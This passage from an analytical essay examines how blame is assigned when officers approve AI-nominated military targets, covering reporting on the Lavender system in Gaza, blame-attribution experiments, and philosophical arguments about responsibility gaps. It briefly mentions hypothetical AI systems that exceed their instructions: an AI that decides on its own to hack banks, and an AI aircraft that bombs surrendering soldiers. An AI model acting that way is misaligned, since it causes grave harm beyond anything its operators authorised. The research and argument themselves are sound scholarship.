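The participants were not trained officers, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus. Training, experience with a particular aid and the knowledge that people may die could all make officers more sceptical. Other differences could make officers rely more on the aid. The participants had everything they needed to solve the puzzle, while an approver may lack a crucial report. They could also leave the chatbot closed, and those who rarely used it did about as well as people without it, whereas an officer starts from the aid's recommendation. An officer will also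 seldom learn within seconds whether she was right, so even a well-motivated one may not get the benefit of such feedback. The third experiment can't show how much the feedback helped, because the same people received both the pay and the feedback.

The experiments show that a person can have a free choice and all the relevant facts and still add little to a machine's answer. Evidence that an approver rarely disagreed therefore doesn't prove that she couldn't have.

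### Lavender

The best-known account of approvers who filtered out almost nothing comes from the war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published in April 2024, described a system that marks suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. His sources said that in the first weeks of the war the Israeli army relied on it almost completely, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

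According to Fortune's summary (2024), the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many suspicious characteristics they matched. The sources said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate in identifying militants. In a passage excerpted by Longreads (2024), one of them said people often served as a "rubber stamp". They normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone.

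The Washington Times (2024) reported that Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand involvement. Fortune said it could not verify their claims. Six insiders are much better evidence than one, but outsiders can't tell how widespread the practices they described were or how long they lasted.

The Israeli military disputed the account and rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. In a response to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Four days after the article appeared, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information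 about alleged targets, according to UPI (2024). The military had already acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database.

A database that combines intelligence about people and presents the result to an officer choosing targets is still a decision aid, so calling Lavender a database does not settle much. The claim about independent examinations matters more because it directly contradicts the 20-second check. Both could be partly true if the rules required an examination and officers under pressure skipped it, or if practice changed during the war. But a written duty to examine each target would not by itself show that anyone had time to do it.

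Nearly nine months into the war, the British defence think tank RUSI said in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders could not fully assess the claims, including +972's, unless the military gave full access to its systems. That September, Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This finding does not establish how long officers spent checking the tools' output.

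If the sources are right, the officers contributed very little to choosing the targets. A 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with only a loose connection to a militant group or none.

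Suppose one in 20 of the wrongly marked people was a woman and the officers caught every such case. They would stop 5 per cent of the errors, like the hurried approver in the invented example. Out of 1,000 nominations they would pass 995, and 9.5 per cent of those would still be wrong. Nobody has published the real proportion, but with any similar figure the officers would miss most of the errors, because they would pass every man wrongly taken for a militant.

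What an approver has to check depends on what the aid has done. Devitt distinguishes systems that recognise objects from systems that combine many sources of data into a theory about who someone is and what they are doing. To check the first kind, an approver needs to see whether, for example, the object really is a truck, while checking the second requires knowing when the combination of data becomes unreliable. According to the sources' account of Lavender, it was the second kind of system, but the officers gave it a check suited to the first.

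By Devitt's standard, officers who could not examine the evidence were too poorly informed to be blamed. But the army reportedly dropped the requirement for a thorough check, which is different from forbidding one, so some officers may have had access to the raw intelligence but not read it, like the major with his unread report. Abraham's sources said that the list was very long and that most people on it were of low importance, which may explain the 20-second checks without excusing them.

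Whoever decided that a brief check was enough, and whoever set the score at which a person became a target, each contributed more to the errors than any one officer at a terminal, because their decisions affected thousands of nominations. An officer who refused a single name might have saved one household. To judge how much authority she had beyond that, an inquiry would have to learn what happened to officers who took ten minutes over a name, and whether they could see anything in that time that they had not seen in the first 20 seconds.

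## Whom people blame when a human and a machine both fail

Most people who judge an officer will know only that a program made a mistake and that she approved it, although an inquiry could establish what she would have seen in ten minutes. Psychologists study such judgments by giving people short descriptions of invented accidents, changing one detail at a time and asking who is to blame. Most of the accidents involve cars or hospitals.

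### A driver and a watcher

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three online experiments with US residents. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the experiments in 2020. Participants read about cars in which one driver steers and a second watches, ready to override. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In the first experiment, 786 people each read about two accidents in which the car killed a pedestrian. In one, the first driver was on a safe course until the second wrongly swerved. In the other, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second did not intervene. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

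When only the watcher made a mistake, human and machine watchers received similar ratings. A human who wrongly overrode a machine scored 86.9, and a machine that wrongly overrode a human scored 83.9. The ratings differed clearly only when both drivers failed. The table gives the average ratings for that accident.

| First driver and watcher | First driver | Watcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
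| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

In both cars that paired a human with a machine, people blamed the human more than the machine, by about 24 points when the human was steering and about 16 when the human was watching. But the human's rating was close to what drivers received in the car with two humans. The difference was larger for the machine, whose rating was 10 to 15 points lower than in the car with two machines. In the second experiment, with 779 people, a machine driving alone received a blame rating of 75.6, while one that shared the car with a human received 59.5 or 48.5, depending on its role.

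The human's presence therefore seems to have reduced blame on the machine without adding much to the blame on the human. This supports the part of Elish's idea about protecting the system, but it is weaker evidence about whether people blame the human too much. Some participants in the second experiment rated the manufacturer instead of the car, and the researchers combined the two sets of ratings, so the human's presence may also reduce blame on the manufacturer.

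An approver is in much the same position as a human watcher who fails to stop a machine's mistake. But the gap in blame between humans and machines almost closed in the third experiment, where 973 people read about cars that could hit either one pedestrian or five. When both the human and the machine driver stayed on course to hit the five, humans scored only three to five points higher for blame, and the researchers did not count this as an effect. An officer who approves a strike knowing that it will kill some bystanders faces a choice more like this one.

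Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people blame drivers less for a crash they were less able to prevent. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and analysed the answers of 238. Each person read one of five versions of a story in which a car had driven itself for a long time, met a situation it could not handle and signalled its driver to take over at once. The driver failed to take over and the car crashed. In one version the driver had been watching the road. In the other four the driver had been distracted, briefly or for longer, by the entertainment screen or by a wandering mind.

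Participants recognised that distraction made the driver less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they did not hold the driver less responsible. Their ratings of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on the responsibility they assigned. In the researchers' statistical model, the driver's responsibility rating was about 56 points higher than the manufacturer's and 65 higher than the car's on a 100-point scale. Participants judged drivers about equally harshly whether their minds had wandered or they had chosen to read the news.

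Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because anyone's attention drifts when they supervise a machine for a long time. But distraction is an awkward way to vary the driver's ability to react, because participants may have thought the driver was at fault for being unable to react, as the major was for not having read the drone report. The attentive driver is a better test, and participants held that driver mainly responsible too, although somewhat less than the distracted one.

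People who would supervise the machine may judge their own role in the same way. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked who would be most responsible for a crash by a self-driving ambulance that needs nobody at the wheel or pedals. For ordinary driving, 21 named the crew on board, eight the system or its manufacturer and five the fire department. For emergency driving, 19 still named the crew. Those who named the crew both times assigned it about 85 per cent of the responsibility. The survey did not specify how the crash happened or whether the crew could have intervened, and the answers may reflect a professional sense of duty more than a view about fault.

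Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, however, cite a 2023 study by Siming Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. Beckers and colleagues expected this adjustment but did not find it. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi also cite a 2025 analysis of social media comments by Heyuan Sun and colleagues, in which the public blamed driving systems and the publicity for the cars as well as human drivers. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a paper on mock jurors, Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations they tested. The paper attributes such conflicting findings to differences in what each study compared.

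### Doctors who follow or overrule a program

A radiologist who receives an AI reading of a scan has a job closer to the approver's, since she decides whether to act on the reading. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Some participants read a version without AI, while others read that an AI program had either missed the bleeding too or detected it.

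When the story contained no AI, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist who had missed the bleeding. The share fell to half when an AI program had missed it too, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the program had found it. The radiologist therefore benefited a little when the program made the same error, but was hurt a good deal more when she contradicted a correct program.

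Some participants also learned how often the program was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. When both the program and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. The military equivalent would be telling the public how many of the aid's nominations were false before asking whether the officer should have trusted it.

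Bernstein's group ran a follow-up with 282 people, described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. Nearly 75 per cent found that a radiologist who had reviewed the scan once had breached the duty of care, but only 53 per cent did when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that a second reading may not help if the AI has also missed the abnormality. Likewise, if an officer whose only source is the aid looks a second time, outsiders might blame her less even though she has learned nothing new.

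Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked people to judge a doctor who receives a program's advice on a chemotherapy dose. The program recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. They surveyed about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and analysed 1,356 answers. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The table gives average ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

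| Program's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07* |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

*The article prints 60.07, evidently a misprint.

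Doctors who rejected advice to give the standard dose scored lowest in every group. They departed from both the program and normal practice, but comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of following the program. In 2020, following the program raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. In the American sample of 2023, it raised the score by only 0.42 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI advice, but the two surveys recruited people through different companies, which could also explain the drop.

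The German doctors were more lenient than the German public in all four cases. Their answers matter because German courts appoint medical experts and rely heavily on them. Officers on a military inquiry might be similarly lenient towards a fellow officer who approved an automated decision, but doctors' judgments of other doctors can't show that.

### Blame for deferring and blame for overruling

Suppose a program nominates a building for attack, and the officer who must approve the strike sees a high score and a blurred photograph. If she approves it and the building turns out to be a home, people will ask why she trusted a machine. If she refuses and fighters in the building later kill a patrol, people will ask why she trusted her own hunch over a program that is usually right. She had the same information in both cases, so better reasoning could not have spared her blame.

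The experiments offer some support for both halves of this bind. Awad's participants blamed human watchers heavily for failing to stop a machine, and Bernstein's blamed radiologists for contradicting a program that was right. For the doctors, though, accepting the program's advice usually drew less blame than rejecting it, and never clearly drew more. A doctor who cared only about avoiding blame would therefore tend to agree with the program, and an officer with the same incentive would tend to approve the machine's recommendation.

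The incentive may be different in targeting. A strike on a family leaves bodies and photographs, while an officer's mistaken rejection of a valid target may never be noticed. If commanders count the nominations she rejects and reporters track civilian deaths, her incentive will also depend on whose judgment she fears more. The medical studies cannot settle this because the patient was harmed in every version.

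An officer who could be blamed for either choice may still deserve criticism, because she may have been careless, as the major was. The criticism is unfair when people would have condemned either choice on the same evidence, because they are then judging her by what happened afterwards.

### A general and a machine pilot

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested a military scenario adapted from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A general sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The study analysed answers from 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and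 the general were on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They rated the AI pilot 0.89 standard deviations less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. They rated the general 0.65 standard deviations more responsible when he had sent the AI, and this effect was similar in all three countries. The average rating for pilot and general together barely changed, so people seem to have shifted some responsibility from the pilot to the general. The draft's closing discussion reverses the direction of the effect on the general, but its reported results are consistent.

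Even when the pilot was an AI, the general received less blame than a human pilot did. Kneer and Christen also cite a 2022 study by Till Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. It is therefore still unclear whether using a machine exposes a commander to more blame or less.

The scenario contains no approver or operator between the general and the aircraft. It also describes a deliberate war crime, whereas an officer who trusts a faulty nomination makes a mistake. If the scenario had included a duty officer, participants might have held her responsible instead of the general, or divided responsibility between them. The result does show that people will blame a commander for a machine's actions when there is no one between the two.

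### Judging with the ending known

People who learn how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In an experiment in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), people read about a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were not told the result put the probability of a British victory at about a third, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half. In a further experiment, the effect remained when people were asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

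Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge a doctor's decision to operate on a man with heart disease. The students read that eight per cent of patients die from the operation. They rated the decision more highly when the patient survived than when he died, although the stated risk was the same in both cases.

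Hindsight bias affects how people judge what the approver knew. After the strike, a small figure in a corner of the photograph is easily recognized as a child, and critics may conclude that the approver should have noticed. Outcome bias can make her approval look reckless even to someone who accepts that the chance of error was one in ten. That person may then assume there must have been a warning, which again makes the disaster seem more foreseeable than it was.

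Military investigators are supposed to judge commanders on the information available at the time. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, Broude and Levy (2019) tested whether people can do this, using three hypothetical operations. One was inspired by an airstrike on a stolen truck at Kunduz in Afghanistan, according to Pursuit's *How do you judge tough military decisions?*. Participants read the same facts, except that some were told civilians had died and others that none had. Knowing the outcome generally influenced their judgments, but expertise reduced the effect somewhat. People with experience of operational decisions may be less prone to this bias than legal experts, which is a reason to include them in an inquiry, but they may also sympathise too readily with a fellow officer.

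Outcome bias cannot explain why Awad's participants blamed humans more than machines, because the pedestrian died whichever driver was human, though it could have raised the ratings of both. Hindsight is a more serious problem in the radiology experiment. The jurors knew that the patient's brain was bleeding, so the program's warning looked correct to them from the start, whereas the radiologist had to decide whether it was a false alarm.

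### How general the tendency is

People in these experiments did not always blame the human more. When only one driver erred, Awad's participants made little distinction between human and machine, and Franklin's blamed automated drivers more. A party's role can matter more than whether it is human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party asked another to make money, and the second decided on its own to hack banks. Participants blamed the hacker more, whether it was the human or the AI.

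The evidence suggests that people blame the human more when they have read that supervising the machine was the human's job and that both failed. An approver has that job, since the rules require her to check what the machine proposes. But most participants judged cases involving cars, many came from online panels in rich countries, and few had any experience of the work they were judging. None of the experiments tested how people blame an officer who approves a target nominated by an AI.

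A high blame rating for the human shows blame concentration only if it exceeds what that person's control and knowledge justify. In the accident in Awad's study, the human watcher could have swerved and did not, so a rating of 73 out of 100 may be fair, and the machine's low rating could be the mistake. Beckers and colleagues come closer to showing excessive blame, because their participants rated the driver's ability to prevent the crash but did not take it into account when assigning blame.

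A better test of how people blame approvers would keep the officer's signature and the civilian deaths the same and vary only whether she could open the drone report. Some participants would read that the report was one click away, as it was for the major, and others that it was on a network she could not access, as it was for the captain. If both groups blamed her equally, they would be blaming her for signing, whether or not she could have seen the report.

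## Too much blame on one person, or blame on no one

Blaming an officer only because she signed off on an automated decision is unfair. Philosophers who write about military AI have worried more about the opposite problem, which they call a responsibility gap. In this case, a machine kills people unjustly and blame seems due, but no person meets the conditions for it.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

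Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons that choose their own targets. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The programmers of a machine that learns cannot foresee or control what it will do.
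3. The commander who sends it into battle does not control what it then chooses to attack.
4. The machine does the choosing, but blaming or punishing a machine makes no sense.
5. There is nobody else to blame.

If all five are true, nobody is to blame when such a machine does something that would be a war crime if a human did it. Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

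Matthias starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals determine who is responsible for what. A manual lists what the machine will do, and anyone who then uses it as described takes over control from the manufacturer. He reasons similarly that someone who burns down his house with a candle has only himself to blame, but that the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode. This arrangement does not work for a machine that learns, because no manual can list behaviour the machine has not yet acquired.

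One of his examples is a group of lifts in an office tower that keep adjusting to the traffic. A lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the program has changed its own settings since the lifts went into service. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve.

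Sparrow describes a case in which an aircraft run by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Kneer and Christen later adapted this case for their experiment. Sparrow thinks that if the makers had warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, responsibility passes to whoever deployed it anyway. He also compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after the children leave home.

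Sparrow grants that if the weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer who ordered the flight is responsible for the deaths it causes. Officers who fire artillery likewise accept that some shells will land off target, and they are responsible when one kills the wrong people. If the machine really chooses its own targets, though, blaming the officer means blaming him for a choice he did not control. The army could instead punish the aircraft by destroying it, but Sparrow holds that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy, and he expects no machine to meet that standard in the foreseeable future.

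### Objections to each premise

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that not all responsibility requires control and foresight. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still owes the parents an answer, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and failed. It would be callous to treat the death as nothing to do with him. Kiener holds people answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users may all meet this condition when an AI system kills someone, so he rejects the view that such cases leave a responsibility gap and argues that they involve an abundance of responsibility.

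But Kiener distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy, and his lorry driver is not blameworthy. His account identifies people who owe explanations and apologies, but it doesn't identify anyone to blame. Those explanations and apologies still matter a good deal to the bereaved. Sparrow himself writes that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were.

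The programmers' excuse is weaker than it sounds, because people who cannot foresee a particular error may still know how often errors will occur. Matthias argues that such rates do not help in deciding who is responsible, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, errors are still possible. But a firm that knows its program wrongly nominates one building in ten can warn its customers or decline to sell, and it may deserve blame if it does neither.

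Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended a similar view in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think the same can hold for AI if its makers keep the failure rate as low as is technically feasible. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that engineers know what reasonable care for a bridge involves, whereas lawyers are still arguing about what it involves for AI.

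Matthias's argument also works best for systems that keep learning after delivery. He accepts that engineers can test a trained neural network, even though they cannot read what it has learned. A system that keeps learning may later behave differently than it did in the tests. If a targeting aid's settings stay fixed between updates, its makers have a better chance of finding its faults than the makers of the lift did.

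The most detailed objection concerning the commander comes from Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), which defines control in terms of orders. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a column of surrendering soldiers after mistaking them for legitimate targets. She did not control whether it bombed that column, because in a similar situation it might have recognised the surrender. But she did control whether people in the region were at risk of a wrongful attack, because there would have been no such risk without her order. Himmelreich thinks this is enough to make her at least partly responsible.

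A defender of Sparrow can answer that exposing people to a risk differs from killing these soldiers. If the risk was small and the mission justified, the commander may have done nothing wrong, even though the soldiers died unjustly. Himmelreich also sets aside what the commander knew, and he limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice whether to deploy the weapon. A commander whose superiors have already put the system into service has less of a choice. Still, a faulty nomination from a decision aid is much more like the mistake Himmelreich's drone makes than the deliberate killing by Sparrow's aircraft.

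Michael Robillard's article *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* disputes the claim about machines, arguing that it is incoherent to treat a weapon as making genuine decisions while denying that it is responsible for them. If the weapon isn't really deciding, then the people behind it are. Sparrow's best answer is his comparison with child soldiers. Children make choices, and the adults who send them to fight don't fully control them, but nobody should hold a child as responsible as an adult.

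Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no gap exists because moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new kinds of technology. He therefore disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt such systems and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. In a loose sense, people hold a program to account when they correct it or withdraw it from use. But a program can't feel remorse or give a dead soldier's family reasons of its own, so this won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Sparrow about what the family is owed.

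Finally, Sparrow's list of candidates for blame is too short. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how each party to an AI system can pass the blame along. Designers say they built only an early framework, testers that the system met every requirement, managers that they took expert advice, and operators that the system acted by itself. Each excuse may be partly true. But ruling out candidates one by one, as Sparrow does, can at most show that nobody had full control. Several people may each have had enough control to deserve some blame. Similarly, Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies already divide responsibility between levels of command, so a weapon's creators and its users' civilian and military superiors can each answer for part of what it does. Champagne and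 Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, would let a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance.

These objections do not refute the narrower claim that nobody deserves blame when everyone took reasonable care and an error nobody could have foreseen killed people. Sparrow accepts that wars have always included such accidents, but he objects to weapons for which they would be typical.

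### What people lose when nobody is to blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of four gaps. Each of the four can open in a command post:

- **Culpability:** an aid nominates the wrong building, and nobody can fairly take the blame, because everyone involved has a good excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** the officer cannot explain to a colleague why the building was on the list, because she doesn't know how the aid works.
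- **Public accountability:** the victims' relatives ask the defence ministry for an explanation and get none, perhaps because a private supplier keeps the program secret.
- **Active responsibility:** before anything goes wrong, the people who ought to prevent such errors do not see this as their job, or lack the training or the nerve to do it.

These gaps can also arise without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies have long produced harms to which so many people contributed that it was hard to hold any one of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. An AI system adds more contributors, and it may also be hard to understand.

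A gap in culpability can also leave people wanting to see a culprit punished when no culprit exists. The philosopher John Danaher called this a retribution gap in 2016 and, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, warned that it could feed the desire for a scapegoat. A responsibility gap can therefore help to produce a moral crumple zone. If a strike kills a family and nobody deserves punishment for it, people will still be angry, and they may blame the officer whose name is in the log.

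### When a human approves each strike

Sparrow wrote about weapons that attack without human approval. He thought requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the problem of blame falling on no one in the short to medium term. He did not expect the requirement to last, because battles would become too fast for human decisions and an enemy could jam the link between the weapon and its overseer.

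Sparrow also saw a difficulty even when humans still have the last word. A fighter pilot may see other aircraft as icons on a display, which a computer has already marked as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether anyone can still hold the pilot responsible if the computer marks a friendly aircraft as a foe and the pilot shoots it down. He leaves the question open.

Matthias deals with human approval in a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it would be the "trivial solution", he writes, but the program is meant for places that have no expert, and nobody would need it if an expert were always present. This reasoning does not apply to a command post, where officers are available and the army wants the program for its speed. But Matthias adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than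 they do or works too fast for them. An officer who approves a decision when the only evidence comes from the program is in much the same position.

By Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists when a machine that can decide but cannot bear responsibility does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. A strike that an officer approved does not fit this definition, because a human authorised it, but a program's nomination of the target may. People would blame a human analyst who nominated a building without checking the age of his sources, but when a program makes the same mistake, there may be no analyst to blame.

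So the argument shows only that there may be nobody to blame for the mistake behind an approved strike. Whether the officer is to blame for approving it depends largely on whether the officer could have discovered the mistake, as the major could and the captain could not. Even the nomination falls into a responsibility gap only if everyone who built the aid, supplied its data and chose its settings also has a good excuse. That will often be hard to believe when the program takes its addresses from a register somebody maintains and applies a threshold somebody chose.

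### Whether institutions create the gap

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, goes further, arguing that any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology itself. He warns of "moral car washing", in which senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence, so that accountability falls more on people at the bottom of the hierarchy than on those at the top. This is similar to agency laundering. He proposes that responsibility should follow authority. Developers would answer for foreseeable limits of the design, operators for judging the immediate situation, commanders for authorising the system's use, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. In his view, a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the right to delegate lethal action to it.

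This is persuasive about most of the failures in the examples so far. Somebody decided that the captain's terminal would not show drone reports, and could have decided otherwise. But Filler also argues that a commander who refuses to use AI that could reasonably reduce civilian deaths may be doing wrong. If so, a commander can be right to deploy a system that will sometimes make errors nobody can predict. Deaths from such an error would result from a justified institutional choice, and it is not clear who would deserve blame for them. Filler can insist that the commander must still answer for the decision and bear its moral weight, but that makes her answerable in something like Kiener's sense without making her culpable.

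His principle also depends on what counts as authority. The captain had the formal right to sign, so she would take the blame for the strike if that counts as authority. If only real authority counts, most of the blame would go to the people who designed her display. Filler wants human judgment to amount to more than procedural approval, which favours real authority. But he also compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire based on an unverified report. That comparison is fair to the major but harsh on an officer who has no means of questioning anything.

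Elke Schwarz is much less confident that institutions can solve the problem. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in *Ethics & International Affairs* on 28 September 2026, she writes that years of scholarship have not resolved the gap in any way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Attention has gone instead to making systems comply with the law and to achieving responsibility "by design". She thinks this work is important but risks hollowing out ethics, because an attack can be lawful and still wrong. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force answer to those it affects and treat them as humans, not as data points.

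Filler agrees with Schwarz that legal compliance is not enough and that responsibility belongs to humans, but they disagree about procedure. He wants armies to build in responsibility through testing, tamper-resistant logs and clear lines of accountability. He calls this "responsibility by design", which Schwarz gives as an example of a distraction. Both have a point. Without clear lines of accountability, investigators may not know whom to question. Yet a ministry could keep a perfect log, identify the person accountable for every step and never explain to a family why their home was on the target list. Schwarz would not count that as responsibility, and the public accountability gap, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define it, would remain.

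### Both failures in one strike

A moral crumple zone and a responsibility gap are opposites for any one person, who receives too much blame in the first and too little in the second. Both can still occur in a single incident, when one person receives far too much blame and others who deserve blame receive none.

Suppose a decision aid nominates as a target a former army depot where a relief agency now houses displaced families. The agency reported this to the military's data office months ago, but nobody there updated the register. The supplier found in trials that the aid gives old records as much weight as new ones, but did not tell the army. The commander allows two minutes for each nomination and has turned down a request for a second analyst, although he knows the staff are rushed. The duty officer notices that the photograph shows no vehicles, which is odd for a depot. She could ask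 the intelligence desk about it, but she approves the strike, and eleven people die.

The table gives each party invented scores from 0 to 10 for the blame it deserves and the blame it receives.

| Party | What it could have done | What it knew | Blame deserved | Blame received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty officer | Ask about the missing vehicles | Something looked odd | 2 | 9 |
| Commander | Allow more time or more staff | Staff were rushed | 5 | 1 |
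| Data office | Update the register | Families lived there | 8 | 0 |
| Supplier | Fix or disclose the fault | The aid trusted old records | 6 | 0 |

Nobody can measure blame this finely, and readers may prefer other numbers. But on any reasonable scoring, the officer had the least control and knowledge and received the most blame. The case meets all four conditions for a moral crumple zone, even though she was slightly at fault.

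This case has no culpability gap in the strict sense, because several people deserve blame, even though they don't receive it. It does have a public accountability gap, because neither the data office nor the supplier explains anything to the relatives. A culpability gap would exist only if all four parties had good excuses. Even then, the officer could receive a 9, and the blame on her would hide the fact that nobody deserved any.

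Giving the officer's surplus blame to the other three would not be enough to correct the scores. She has seven points too many, but they are 18 points short between them, so they would still be 11 short. The scores people deserve add up to 21 and the scores they receive add up to 10, and the two totals need not match.

The blame each person deserves depends on that person's own control, knowledge and duties, so there is no fixed sum to divide among them. Vasquez's fault, for example, did not lessen Uber's. If investigators discover that a second official at the data office read the agency's report and ignored it, that official deserves blame and the first deserves no less than before. If they find that the supplier could not have known about the fault, the supplier's score falls to zero and the officer's stays at 2.

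One person's conduct can affect how much blame another deserves only by changing what the other could do or know. If the supplier had assured the army that the aid discounted old records, the officer would have had more reason to trust the nomination and a better excuse for approving it. Her score would fall because she was misinformed, not because the supplier had taken a share of the blame.

Compensation is different because the total is fixed. If a court awards the families a million dollars, the army owes less for every dollar the supplier pays. People may carry this reasoning over to blame, which would fit how Kneer and Christen's participants judged the general and the AI pilot. A ministry that blames the officer can take advantage of this, because once she has taken most of the blame, little may seem to be left for anyone else.

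### How closing the gap can create a crumple zone

Governments and armies often respond to fears of a responsibility gap by promising that a human will remain responsible. When Sparrow contacted the manager of a US Army robotics programme for his 2007 article, the manager was quick to insist that a human would approve any decision to use lethal force. Filler reports that China also affirmed that humans must stay responsible for military AI, in a paper for talks under a United Nations weapons convention.

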